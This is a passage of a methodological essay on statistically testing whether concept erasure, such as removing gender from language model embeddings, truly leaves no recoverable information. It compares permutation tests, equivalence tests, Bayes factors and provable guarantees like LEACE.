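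The solution is to fit the eraser on a separate sample and then keep it fixed. If its output on new biographies is independent of gender, every arrangement of the new labels is equally likely. The test then repeats probe training, cross-validation and selection among probes for each shuffle of those labels. Selection among erasers has to happen beforehand, on other data. When Avitan and colleagues select the erasure step whose test score is closest to chance, the test labels influence the representation, and shuffling them afterwards cannot correct for it.

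### Scores below chance

If researchers fit the eraser on all the data before splitting it for probing, the probe can score well below 50%. This is an artefact of the design, although it looks like especially thorough erasure.

Suppose the eraser has made the women's average vector equal to the men's over the whole dataset, and the data is then split into two halves, each with half the women and half the men. By chance, the women in the first half may average 0.1 on some coordinate and the men −0.1. If both genders average 0 overall, the women in the second half must average −0.1 and the men 0.1. A probe trained on the first half learns that high values mean "female", but in the second half high values are more common among men.

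The same holds for all coordinates together. Let d₁ be the women's average vector minus the men's in the first half, and d₂ the same difference in the second half. The halves have equal weight, so the difference over all the data is the average of the two:

½ · (d₁ + d₂) = 0, and therefore d₂ = −d₁.

A simple linear probe measures how far each vector extends along d₁ and classifies it as "female" if it falls above the midpoint. The women's vectors lie further along d₁ than the men's in the first half, but in the second half a gap of exactly the same size runs the other way, so most of the probe's predictions there are wrong.

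A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Assume k uncorrelated coordinates with equal spread, and m women and m men in each half. The accuracy on the second half is then about

Φ(−½ · √(k/m)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 768 coordinates and 500 people of each gender in each half, the expected accuracy is 27%. With 3,000 of each it is 40%, and with 50,000 of each it is 47.5%. Real coordinates are correlated, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and probably makes the effect smaller.

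Neuroscientists ran into this problem before it came up for language models. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from brain scans. Men have larger brains on average, and the researchers wanted to know whether the scans differed in any other way. They used regression to estimate how each feature depends on brain size, and subtracted that part. When they did this on the whole dataset before cross-validation, accuracy fell significantly below chance in all their analyses of white matter and in some of those of grey matter.

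Snoek and colleagues reproduced the effect with random data that contained no signal. The stronger the correlation between the variable they removed and the one they predicted, the lower the accuracy fell. With a perfect correlation and 1,000 features, the classifier got 0% right. That case is effectively concept erasure, because the variable removed is also the variable predicted, and the regression makes the two class averages equal. They traced the failure to features whose relation to the label changes sign between training and test data. A measure of this shift had a correlation of −0.93 with accuracy across their simulations.

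Such a bias can also hide information. A nonlinear probe might gain ten points of accuracy from real traces of gender in the erased vectors, then lose ten points to the reversed averages. It would score 50%, and the researchers would report successful erasure. A permutation test that keeps the eraser fixed would not reveal the problem, because the eraser did not equalise the averages for the shuffled labels. Their scores therefore centre on chance, and a real score at or below that centre gives a large p-value. Checking the lower end of the distribution as well would at least expose the extreme cases. If the probe scores lower on the real labels than on nearly all the shuffled ones, information about the real labels has leaked into the design.

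A score slightly below chance, like the two that Avitan and colleagues report, needs no such explanation, because sampling error can account for it.

As a remedy, Snoek and colleagues recommend fitting the regression on the training folds only and applying it unchanged to the test fold. On the random data, this brought accuracy back to chance at every level of correlation. On the brain scans, accuracy was again above chance, though lower than without the correction.

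For concept erasure, this remedy also requires researchers to divide the training folds again, with one part for the eraser and the other for the probe, so that the probe does not learn from the examples used to fit the eraser.

### Absence as the null hypothesis

When a permutation test done this way rejects the null hypothesis that no concept information remains, it gives good evidence that some does. A non-significant result is still weak evidence that the information is absent, even with shuffled labels.

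One of Alve's real datasets, used to predict depression from smartphone data, illustrates this. Only 7 of the 38 students had depression. The AUC was 0.636 and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.17, but the 95% confidence interval for the AUC ran from 0.39 to 0.86. The phone data may therefore contain nothing relevant to depression, or enough to predict it quite accurately.

The erased dialect vectors that Simai and colleagues tested are a clearer case. With 1,000 tweets per subsample, the test never rejected independence, but with 5,000 it did so in 13 of 20 subsamples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. The vectors were the same, so they had contained dialect information even when the test didn't detect it. Simai and colleagues also conclude that the remaining dependence "takes thousands of samples to detect".

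This also gives researchers an incentive to be less careful. A small sample, a weak probe or a badly chosen kernel makes rejection less likely, which makes it easier to report that the concept is gone. Shuffling the labels cannot remove that incentive, because it only shows what scores look like when there is nothing to find. To count a low score as evidence that the concept is nearly absent, researchers would have to use an equivalence test, in which they reverse the hypotheses and try to reject the claim that the remaining information is at least as large as some stated margin.

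## The view that leftover information must be bounded below a stated margin

Supporters of equivalence tests think researchers who claim absence should bear the burden of proof. The *margin*, δ, is the largest advantage that still counts as absence, and researchers may claim near-absence only if the data rule out an advantage of δ or more.

If a probe is right on exactly 50 of 100 balanced test examples, a significance test finds no sign of the concept. But a probe with a true accuracy of 55% would score 50 or lower about 18% of the time, so the data cannot rule out an advantage of five percentage points over chance, and an equivalence test with δ = 0.05 is inconclusive. Equivalence testing therefore keeps a small or noisy study from appearing to show absence, as it would under the usual practice.

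The method comes from drug trials, in which the maker of a generic drug has to show that its product delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, criticised the standard analysis of the time, in which researchers declared two drugs equivalent if a test found no difference between them and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin.

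Schuirmann showed that a study can fail this rule because it is more precise. In one example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. A study with a standard error of 6 passes, but one with a standard error of 2 fails because it is precise enough to show that the difference is not zero. An equivalence test passes the precise study and fails the other. In the precise study, a true difference of 20 lies five standard errors from the observed value, so the data rule it out. In the other study, it lies only 1.7 standard errors away, slightly less than the test requires at that sample size. Someone who reports a non-significant probe score and adds that the test set was large is following the rule Schuirmann criticised.

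In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommended the method to psychologists. One psychology journal had published 108 articles containing the words "no effect", and nearly all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Lakens also states that no test can support the claim that an effect is exactly zero, so researchers have to state the smallest effect they want to rule out.

### Two one-sided tests

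For a probe scored on balanced classes, the null hypothesis is that its true accuracy is either at least ½ + δ or at most ½ − δ. Researchers test each half separately at the 5% level. If a is the observed accuracy and SE its standard error, they can claim near-absence when

(a − (½ + δ)) / SE ≤ −1.645 and (a − (½ − δ)) / SE ≥ 1.645,

where 1.645 is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds 5% of the time. Rearranging gives

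a + 1.645 · SE ≤ ½ + δ and a − 1.645 · SE ≥ ½ − δ.

The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, so the procedure checks whether that interval lies inside the margin. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% error rate because it leaves out 5% at each end, and the true accuracy cannot be both too high and too low. If the true advantage is δ or more, researchers will wrongly claim near-absence at most 5% of the time.

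The same procedure works for the AUC, but the AUC and accuracy need different margins. When two normal distributions with equal variance nearly coincide, the AUC exceeds one half by about 1.4 times as much as the best possible accuracy does.

The upper test alone is enough if the claim is only that the probe does not beat chance by δ or more. Lakens calls this one-sided test a test for inferiority. It compares ½ + δ with the 95% upper bound, which is the upper end of the 90% interval.

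A claim about information in the representation requires both the upper and lower tests, because reversing the answers of a probe with a true accuracy of 40% gives an accuracy of 60%. The lower test also detects the below-chance scores that can result from fitting the eraser before splitting the data. These scores would pass the upper test at any margin.

### Exact bounds and two worked examples

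The formulas above rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is accurate for thousands of test examples but less so for small samples or accuracies near 0% or 100%. The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the binomial distribution directly. If a probe is right on k of n unrelated examples, its 95% upper bound is the accuracy p for which

P(k or fewer right answers) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

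where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. With any higher accuracy, a score this low would be even less likely, so the data rule it out. The lower bound uses the probability of k or more right answers in the same way. These bounds hold at every sample size and err slightly on the side of caution.

The table applies them to four results on balanced test sets. The p-values are for the ordinary test of whether the probe beats chance.

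| Right answers | p-value | 90% interval | Absence within 3 points | Absence within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0.54 | 41.4% to 58.6% | not shown | not shown |
| 520 of 1,000 | 0.11 | 49.4% to 54.6% | not shown | not shown |
| 1,012 of 2,000 | 0.30 | 48.7% to 52.5% | shown | not shown |
| 50,800 of 100,000 | below 0.000001 | 50.5% to 51.1% | shown | shown |

The probe gave 1,012 right answers out of 2,000, or 50.6%, which is not significantly better than chance. The upper bound on its accuracy is about 52.5% (52.4% by the normal approximation). Because this bound is below 53% but above 52%, the researchers could claim near-absence for this probe if they had chosen δ = 0.03, but not if they had chosen δ = 0.02. A probe with a true accuracy of 52% would score this low about 11% of the time.

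The probe gets 50,800 of 100,000 answers right, or 50.8%, which is five standard errors above chance. Some information about the concept is certainly left, and the total variation distance between the two classes is probably at least 0.01, twice the probe's smallest plausible advantage over chance. But the upper bound on the probe's accuracy is about 51.1%, so the result supports absence within a margin of two percentage points. Under a significance test, this study would count as a failed erasure and the study with 2,000 examples as a success, even though the larger study puts a tighter limit on the probe's accuracy.

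Lakens lists four possible outcomes: an effect can be only detectably different from zero, only equivalent to zero, both, or neither. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot control, uses three verdicts. The result is equivalent if the interval is inside the margin, different if the interval is completely outside it, and inconclusive otherwise.

Inconclusive results may be the most common kind. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) re-examined published test results for language models compressed to save memory. Of 1,398 comparisons of community-made versions with their originals, 4.9% showed equivalence within two points and 26.5% showed a detectable difference. In 69.2%, the data supported neither conclusion.

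Avitan and colleagues' erasure results could not have met this standard at their half-point threshold, whatever score they obtained. With 2,400 test examples and roughly balanced labels, a 90% interval is about 3.4 points wide.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's test set is much larger, so it gives a useful bound on their probe's true accuracy, which is probably less than 0.9 points above their chance level. But this is plain accuracy on unbalanced labels, so it does not bound the advantage. One can bound the advantage by averaging a 97.5% upper bound on the probe's accuracy for women with another for men.

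### Related test examples

When test examples are related, the binomial interval is too narrow, which makes near-absence too easy to claim. In the earlier example of 50 tweets from each of 40 authors, suppose the probe's successes on two tweets by the same author have a correlation of 0.1. This multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 and the standard error by 2.4. For 1,012 correct answers out of 2,000, the upper bound rises from 52.5% to just over 55%, so a result that seemed to show absence within a three-point margin does not show it even within five points.

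A *clustered bootstrap* accounts for groups of related examples, such as tweets by the same author. If the test set has 40 authors, researchers draw 40 at random from them, allowing repeats, and score the probe on all the tweets by the authors drawn. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 90% of the scores form a 90% confidence interval. The method also works for the AUC. The binomial formula is unsuitable for the AUC even when the examples are unrelated, because each example is used in many comparisons.

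The bootstrap can fail when the scores do not vary. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, trained a language model to report whether its internal activations had been altered, and on new trials it was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The bootstrap interval shrank to a single point, because resampling perfect answers always gives perfect answers. Under a binomial bound, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. The same problem can occur with an erased representation if a probe gives the same answer to every test input, because its balanced accuracy is then exactly 50% in every resample.

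If the claim is about a method of training probes, the interval also has to reflect variation between training runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) treats the AUC from each run as one observation and applies the two tests to those values.

### Margins chosen before and after the data

The 5% limit on false claims holds only if the margin does not depend on the test results. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) gives the extreme example of a researcher who obtains a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and then sets the margin at 0.51. Anyone who chooses margins this way will always find equivalence, whatever the true effect is.

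European drug regulators, whom Campbell and Gustafson quote, let a company report a narrower range than it planned after seeing the results, but not a wider one. If the planned limits for a ratio were 0.80 to 1.25, a company whose interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15 may report the narrower range, but a company whose interval runs from 0.75 to 1.20 may not move the limits to include it. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this encourages companies to start with the widest margin they can defend.

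A margin stated in advance can still be unreasonable. Two trials of the anticoagulant ximelagatran met their planned margin of two percentage points, but a US regulatory committee later judged that margin too generous. Regulators accepted an inhaled insulin even though its maker had not specified a margin, because a standard margin for insulins already existed. Concept erasure has no such standard, so a margin chosen after seeing the results is harder to defend.

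Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, propose reporting the bound itself instead of a pass-or-fail verdict. In the example with 1,012 right answers, the researchers would report that the probe's advantage is below 0.025 with 95% confidence. An auditor who tolerates 0.03 and another who tolerates 0.01 can both use that figure. Koobs and Koning argue that a test at one fixed margin suits only decisions that depend solely on whether the effect is below that margin.

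I think Koobs and Koning are right about reporting, and Campbell and Gustafson's extreme case does not count against them. A test is useless if its margin always passes, but that margin is still a valid upper confidence bound. The confidence level has to be fixed beforehand, because computing bounds at many levels and picking an attractive one invalidates the guarantee. The exception is bounds from a method designed for this, which Koobs and Koning also provide.

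Recent studies of language models have used bounds taken from the data. In the main part of the introspection study, Ferrara altered the internal activations of ordinary language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' answers had an AUC of about 0.5007. Ferrara did not fix a margin, but reported the smallest one at which both tests would pass:

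δ = AUC − 0.5 + z · SE,

where z is 1.645 for the 5% level. The formula applies when the AUC is above one half, and the standard error came from a bootstrap that kept related runs together. The AUC was less than 0.11 percentage points above chance at the 5% level, and less than 0.15 points above it at a much stricter level. As in the example with 100,000 test cases, the data also excluded an effect of exactly zero.

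These bounds cover only sampling error. Ferrara dropped pairs with unreadable answers. Counting those answers as no evidence of a change would have reversed the sign of the estimated effect and moved it by 32 times its original size. If the AUC had moved in proportion, it would have ended up about two points below chance, far outside a margin of 0.15 points. A probe study can face similar choices, such as which test examples to exclude.

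Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how scores change when a newer version replaces a language model that grades research proposals. Giving both versions the same background facts narrowed the gap between their scores by an estimated 0.060 standard deviations, and the data ruled out effects of 0.143 or more. They call 0.143 an exclusion bound and do not claim equivalence, because they had not said beforehand which effects would be too small to matter. They treat the result as inconclusive where the bound was as wide as 0.427.

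Erasure researchers could make the same distinction. They could report that advantages of 0.025 or more are excluded without having stated a margin in advance, but they would need to have stated one to claim that gender is absent.

A margin can also depend on the data less directly. *Learned but Not Read* (2026), a study of models that predict eye movements, sets its margin at 20% of the improvement that another method achieved on the same test set, and labels the analysis exploratory. Singh audited 16 claims that compressed models were as good as the originals and found that none had declared a margin beforehand. In an early version of the audit, Singh used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, but later withdrew this analysis because those figures were results, not standards anyone had set.

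### A bound on the trained probe

The main objection to this approach is that the bound applies only to the trained probe, not to the information in the representation, however large the test set is.

Ferrara's results show how much information a model's activations can hold that its answers don't reveal. The models' answers were within 0.15 points of chance, but a linear probe on the same activations detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other. The first model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, so the AUC of its answers was exactly 0.500, but the confidence it stated alongside them had an AUC of 0.647. An equivalence test on the answers alone would have been badly misleading about the information available, even though it would have been correct about the answers.

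Too little training data can have the same effect. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to find where a language model predicts text worse than its confidence suggests. For one model with 896 numbers per representation, probes trained on fewer than about 400,000 words or word pieces scored near the floor, with very little variation between runs. With more than about 540,000, the signal appeared. Carmichael warns that a narrow interval does not show that a probe had enough data to detect the signal.

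Carmichael also reports an equivalence test in which a small, untuned neural network probe matched the linear probe to within 0.03 on a correlation scale across ten models. But after tuning, the network beat the linear probe by more than 0.03 in six of the seven models where the signal was clearly present.

Defenders of equivalence testing can reply that the claim should be worded to match the evidence. A report might say, with 95% confidence, that a two-layer network trained on 50,000 biographies with tuned settings has an advantage below 0.02 on new biographies. Lakens accepts the same limit in psychology, that equivalence holds only for the measure tested and another measure might still find an effect. This wording answers the objection for readers interested only in such probes, but knowing whether the information is gone requires a bound on the best possible probe.

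Testing several probes makes the claim broader, and it requires no correction for multiple testing if researchers claim near-absence only when every probe passes the equivalence test. Suppose they test ten probes, each at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one probe has a true advantage of δ or more, and that probe has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance of wrongly claiming near-absence is therefore also at most 5%. In Akbari and colleagues' experiment with the simplified eraser, the network probes would have passed, but the support vector machine, with 80% accuracy, would have failed at any reasonable margin, so near-absence could not have been claimed.

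If researchers test twenty erasers and report only the one that passes, that eraser may have passed by luck, since each of the twenty had its own chance of doing so. Researchers therefore have to choose the eraser on other data before testing it.

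## The view that evidence for absence should be weighed with Bayes factors

An equivalence test can show that a probe's advantage is small, but not that it is zero. Supporters of Bayes factors think data can favour exactly zero, provided that researchers state what they would expect to see if some information were left. A *Bayes factor* compares how well the two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no information) / P(data | some information).

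"No information" means a true accuracy of 50%, but "some information" covers many possible accuracies. Researchers therefore have to specify a *prior distribution*, or prior, which gives the plausibility of each accuracy if the "some information" hypothesis were true. The denominator of the Bayes factor is the probability of the data at each accuracy, averaged over the prior.

If BF₀₁ is 10, the data are ten times as probable if no concept information remains as if some does. Multiplying BF₀₁ by someone's prior odds that none remains gives their new odds. A sceptic who gave an eraser a one in ten chance of removing everything, or odds of 1 to 9, would now have odds of 10 to 9, slightly better than even.

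By convention, a BF₀₁ above 3 is "substantial" evidence for absence and one above 10 is "strong". Values below 1/3 and 1/10 are, respectively, substantial and strong evidence for presence. A value near 1 means the data favour neither hypothesis. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* and *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence* (2020) both list the ability to distinguish evidence of absence from uninformative data as an advantage of the method.

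### Fifteen null results in cancer biology

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated published experiments and treated 15 of the original effects as null results. By one of its criteria, a replication succeeded if neither the original result nor the new one was significant. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed these effects with methods designed to measure evidence of absence.

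| Criterion, applied to both studies | Successes out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Not significant | 11 |
| Equivalence test, margin of 0.74 standard deviations | 4 |
| BF₀₁ above 3 | 1 |

The margin of 0.74 is generous, and the equivalence tests would have reached 11 successes only with an unrealistic margin of more than 2. Most of the null results were uninformative. In one pair of studies, both estimated effects were large, but the samples were too small for either to be significant. The Bayes factors were 1/1.1 and 1/1.8, slightly in favour of an effect. The one success by Bayes factor was a pair with larger samples and smaller estimates, with Bayes factors of 5 and 4.1 in favour of no effect. That pair narrowly failed the equivalence test.

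Three other effects showed the opposite disagreement. With sample sizes of 514 in the original study and 1,153 in the replication, the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero but compatible with one inside the margin. The same would happen with the earlier probe, which was right on 50,800 of 100,000 test examples. If "some information" means that every accuracy from 50% to 55% is equally plausible, the Bayes factor favours leftover information by nearly 29,000 to 1. Yet the equivalence test supports absence within two percentage points. The Bayes factor is the better choice here for finding out whether any information is left, while the equivalence test is better if only leftovers above two points matter.

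### Bayes factors in brain decoding

Brain decoding is similar to probing. Researchers record magnetic fields or voltages around participants' heads while the participants look at, say, red and green shapes, and train a classifier to tell from the recording which colour a person saw. They test whether the average accuracy across participants is above chance. They express the effect as the average accuracy minus chance, divided by the standard deviation across participants.

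Teichmann, Moerel and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirically Driven Guide on Using Bayes Factors for M/EEG Decoding*, recommend a *half-Cauchy* prior for this effect. The prior is highest at zero and falls off slowly, so small effects are more plausible than large ones, but large ones remain possible. They exclude negative effects because they regard below-chance accuracy as meaningless. They use a standard width of 0.707, and wider priors made little difference to their results.

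They also remove the part of the curve between 0 and 0.5, which leaves a gap between the null hypothesis and the smallest effect in the alternative. The null hypothesis is still an effect of exactly zero, but a very small observed effect now counts as evidence for absence, because it is closer to zero than to 0.5. They do this because real recordings do not give exactly 50% accuracy even when there is nothing to decode. The brain cannot contain information about a shape's colour before the shape appears, yet in their earlier studies the largest effects during this period averaged 0.39, and some reached about 0.5.

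Barnett and Fleming (2026), in *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, use the same gap for the same reason. Smit, Ramírez-Haro and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid visual engagement in neural processing of detailed touch interactions*, use it because they consider smaller effects irrelevant, but drop it when analysing single frequencies and small groups of electrodes, where they expect smaller effects. Used this way, the gap is a judgement about which effects matter, much like the margin in an equivalence test.

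The gap greatly affects the result. Suppose a study has 30 participants whose average accuracy is exactly at chance. BF₀₁ is about 5 if the half-Cauchy prior starts at zero and more than 700 if it starts at 0.5, so most of the apparent strength of the evidence comes from the gap. Teichmann and colleagues write that substantial evidence for absence is nearly impossible to find without the gap. That is too strong if the threshold is 3, since BF₀₁ is about 5 here without it.

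Barnett and Fleming tested 29 participants to find out whether the brain represents seeing nothing in the same way as the number zero. They trained classifiers on one task and tested them on the other, and the average Bayes factors favoured chance performance by between about 140 and 2,800 to 1. They call this decisive, but the evidence would probably have been much weaker with a prior starting at zero. Their control analyses are more persuasive. Classifiers could detect each kind of absence within its own task, and a colour classifier worked across tasks, so the recordings and methods could detect at least one kind of shared information. Erasure researchers could run similar controls by training the same probe on the original vectors, and by training it to predict a different concept from the erased vectors.

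The gap can also turn a significant effect into evidence of absence. With 80 participants and an average effect of 0.25, an ordinary one-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.014, but the Bayes factor with the prior starting at 0.5 would favour chance by more than 20 to 1. This may be reasonable if effects of 0.25 are typical when there is nothing to decode, but whether they are depends on the number of participants. The standard error of the effect is about 0.24 with 18 participants, the number in Teichmann and colleagues' example, and about 0.11 with 80, so effects near 0.5 will arise by chance much more often in the smaller study.

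A cutoff of 0.5 makes even less sense for probes on a language model, because there are no participants to compute a standard deviation across. Researchers could use the standard deviation across training runs instead, but if chance is 50%, a probe with 52% accuracy would have an effect of 4 if its runs varied by half a percentage point and 0.4 if they varied by five points. It is simpler to state the prior in terms of accuracy.

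### How the prior changes the result

Suppose a probe is right on 510 of 1,000 balanced test examples. If its true accuracy is 50%, the probability of exactly 510 right answers is 0.0207.

One alternative hypothesis is that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Every number of right answers from 0 to 1,000 then has the same probability, 1/1,001, or about 0.0010. BF₀₁ is therefore about 21, which counts as strong evidence for absence.

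Another is that only accuracies from 50% to 55% are possible, again all equally plausible. The probability of 510 right answers is then

(1/0.05) · ∫ C(1000, 510) · p⁵¹⁰ · (1 − p)⁴⁹⁰ dp ≈ 0.0146,

with the integral running from 0.50 to 0.55. BF₀₁ is now about 1.4, so the same data hardly favour either hypothesis. The table adds some other alternatives.

| Accuracy if some information is left | BF₀₁ for 510 of 1,000 |
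|---|---|
| Exactly 51% | 0.8 |
| Exactly 52% | 1.0 |
| Exactly 55% | 20 |
| Anywhere from 50% to 55% | 1.4 |
| Anywhere from 50% to 60% | 2.8 |
| Anywhere from 50% to 100% | 14 |
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 21 |

The widest alternative predicts the result poorly because it gives only a 5% probability to accuracies between 50% and 55%. It assigns the same probability to 200, 510 and 900 correct answers. A Bayes factor of 21 therefore mainly shows that the probe's accuracy is near 50%, which is already obvious from its score.

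After erasure, researchers usually want to know whether a small amount of information remains, so the alternative from 50% to 55% fits their question better. Much more information sometimes remains, as with the support vector machine that reached 80%, but a score of 510 rules out such an accuracy for this probe. Including large accuracies in the alternative makes the Bayes factor favor absence more strongly, but it provides no evidence against an accuracy of 52%, which predicts the data as well as 50% does. An equivalence test with a three-point margin would be inconclusive because the 90% interval extends to nearly 54%.

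Published research has the same problem. Simonsohn (2019), in *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers*, found that all ten papers used a default alternative, and re-analysed three of them. One had 16 participants and reported a Bayes factor of 4.2 in favour of no effect. But the data were 1.3 times as likely under a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations as under no effect, and the confidence interval ran from −0.32 to 0.67. Another paper, on whether children return favours, reported a similar Bayes factor of about 5. Its conclusion was better supported because the confidence interval was narrow enough to exclude most effects of interest, but the two Bayes factors alone would not have revealed this difference.

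*Bayes factors cannot provide evidence for the null hypothesis* argues that when a Bayes factor shows that the data fit "no effect" better than one particular alternative, this is not evidence that there is no effect. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* adds that the recommended default priors usually bias the result for or against the null hypothesis.

### The Bayesian reply

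Defenders of Bayes factors reply that the result should depend on the alternative. According to *Prior sensitivity in theory testing*, a prior can express what a theory predicts, so theories with different predictions should receive different Bayes factors. Rouder, Morey and colleagues argue that valid testing always requires a well-specified alternative, and that significance tests only appear to do without one. On this view, 21 and 1.4 are both correct because they were calculated with different alternatives.

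The data can also help choose between alternatives. *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, points out that dividing two Bayes factors with the same null hypothesis compares their alternatives directly. Here 21 divided by 1.4 is about 15, so the alternative from 50% to 55% predicted the data about 15 times as well as the one from 0% to 100%. A researcher who reports only the 21 is comparing "no information" with the alternative that predicted the data less well.

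Another post on the same blog, *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, defends this sensitivity because it makes Bayes factors coherent, meaning that they give the same result whether researchers analyse the data all at once or in batches. Suppose the probe is right on 255 of the first 500 examples and 255 of the next 500. With the widest alternative, the first batch gives a BF₀₁ of about 16. It also updates the alternative, which now concentrates on accuracies near 51%, so the second batch gives a BF₀₁ of only about 1.3. Multiplying the two gives about 21, the same as analysing all 1,000 examples at once.

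This is a good defence of the mathematics, but the example also supports the critics. Nearly all the evidence for absence came from the first batch, when most of the alternative's probability was still on accuracies far from 50%. Once that probability was concentrated close to 51%, another 500 examples added very little evidence.

I think the Bayesian reply justifies using Bayes factors, but not default priors. For a claim about erasure, researchers should state the alternative hypothesis in terms of accuracy before they see the test results, and explain why erasure could plausibly leave that much information behind. BMC Biology's rules for registered reports, which a journal reviews before the results are known, already require authors to specify the prior. Authors must also keep collecting data until the Bayes factor reaches 6 in either direction, although those with limited resources may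 set a maximum sample size. Pawel and colleagues recommend reporting how the result changes under other priors, as in the table above.

A Bayes factor does not limit the rate of false claims in the way that an equivalence test does. Teichmann and colleagues say that researchers need not correct for testing many time points if they treat each Bayes factor as a measure of evidence. For yes-or-no conclusions that depend on several tests, they recommend reporting corrected p-values as well. This advice would apply to a claim that information about gender is gone from every layer of a model.

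#### Scores below chance

The alternative from 50% to 55% also has a weakness, because it covers only accuracies above chance. If the probe were right on 500 of 1,000 examples, BF₀₁ would be about 2.5, slightly below the usual threshold. If it were right on only 450, BF₀₁ would rise to about 11, which counts as strong evidence for absence, even though that score is more than three standard errors below chance.

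Brain researchers may have good reason to ignore scores below chance, but after erasure such a score can indicate leftover information. An alternative hypothesis that covers true accuracies from 45% to 55% would account for this. For 450 right answers out of 1,000, it gives a Bayes factor of about 30 against a true accuracy of 50%.

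## The view that absence should be guaranteed by construction

Supporters of guarantees by construction think researchers should choose an eraser whose effect they can prove. A theorem then limits what any probe in a stated class can recover, including probes that nobody has trained, and researchers need data only to check the theorem's assumptions. Researchers who use permutation tests, equivalence tests or Bayes factors instead judge an eraser only by the vectors it produces.

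Much of the current work builds on two 2023 methods, LEACE and FARE. LEACE edits vectors so that linear probes fail to recover the concept. FARE replaces each input with one of a limited number of codes, so researchers can bound the accuracy of any probe by counting.

### The equal-means theorem

Let C be 1 for women and 0 for men. A linear predictor computes a score b + w · x from a representation x, and a loss function penalises scores that fit the true label badly. Belrose and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent:

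- For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant.
- Women and men have the same average vector.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with C.

A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error both have this property.

The second and third conditions are equivalent because, if a share p of the biographies is about women,

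Cov(xᵢ, C) = p · (1 − p) · (women's average of xᵢ − men's average of xᵢ).

If women and men have the same average vector, no linear predictor of gender can have a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Replacing each person's score with the average score for their gender cannot increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. A linear predictor's average score for each gender is the score it gives that gender's average vector, so the replacement gives everyone the same score, as a constant predictor would.

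For the converse, suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant under cross-entropy. The best constant gives everyone a probability p of being a woman. Starting from there, a small change in the weight wᵢ changes the expected loss at the rate

E[(p − C) · xᵢ] = −Cov(xᵢ, C).

The covariance must be zero for every coordinate, because otherwise a small step in one direction would lower the loss. The averages must therefore be equal.

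Many erasers satisfy these conditions, including one that replaces every vector with zeros. LEACE is the linear edit that does so while changing the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, removes the direction in which the class averages differ, and reverses the rescaling:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ),

where W does the rescaling, W⁺ reverses it, P projects onto the direction to remove, and μ is the overall average.

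Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus the concept, also coded as +1 or −1. Deleting the second coordinate removes the concept with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which also removes the concept but with a mean squared change of only 1.

### From the fitting sample to new data

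LEACE makes the averages exactly equal only in its fitting sample, so a linear probe at chance there is no evidence about new data.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on celebrity photographs, using four vision models and 85 pairs of attributes. After LEACE, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data in every case. On new photographs, they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

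The eraser removes a direction estimated from a finite sample, so it misses part of the difference between the population averages. He and colleagues show that, for a concept that was easy to read before erasure, the squared distance left between the averages is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the size of the fitting sample. With balanced classes, it is about 4d/n in units of the spread within each class. If both classes are normally distributed over 768 coordinates, the best linear probe would then be right about 61% of the time when the eraser is fitted on 10,000 biographies, 53.5% on 100,000 and 50.6% on 4 million.

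Checking the guarantee on new data does not require a probe, because the only question is whether two average vectors are equal. The standard test is Hotelling's T². For m new biographies, half of them about women,

T² = (m/4) · Dᵀ S⁻¹ D,

where D is the difference between the two sample averages and S is the covariance within the classes, leaving out the direction that LEACE removed. If the population averages are equal, T² is about d on average. Researchers can also shuffle the labels to obtain its chance distribution.

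However, the population averages are almost never exactly equal after LEACE. The leftover difference raises T² by about d · m/n on average. With 768 coordinates, the test would reject equality more often than not even if the new sample were only a tenth as large as the fitting sample. An upper bound on the distance between the averages is therefore more useful than a significance test. If that distance is Δ, the best linear predictor under squared error explains a share

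Δ² / (4 + Δ²)

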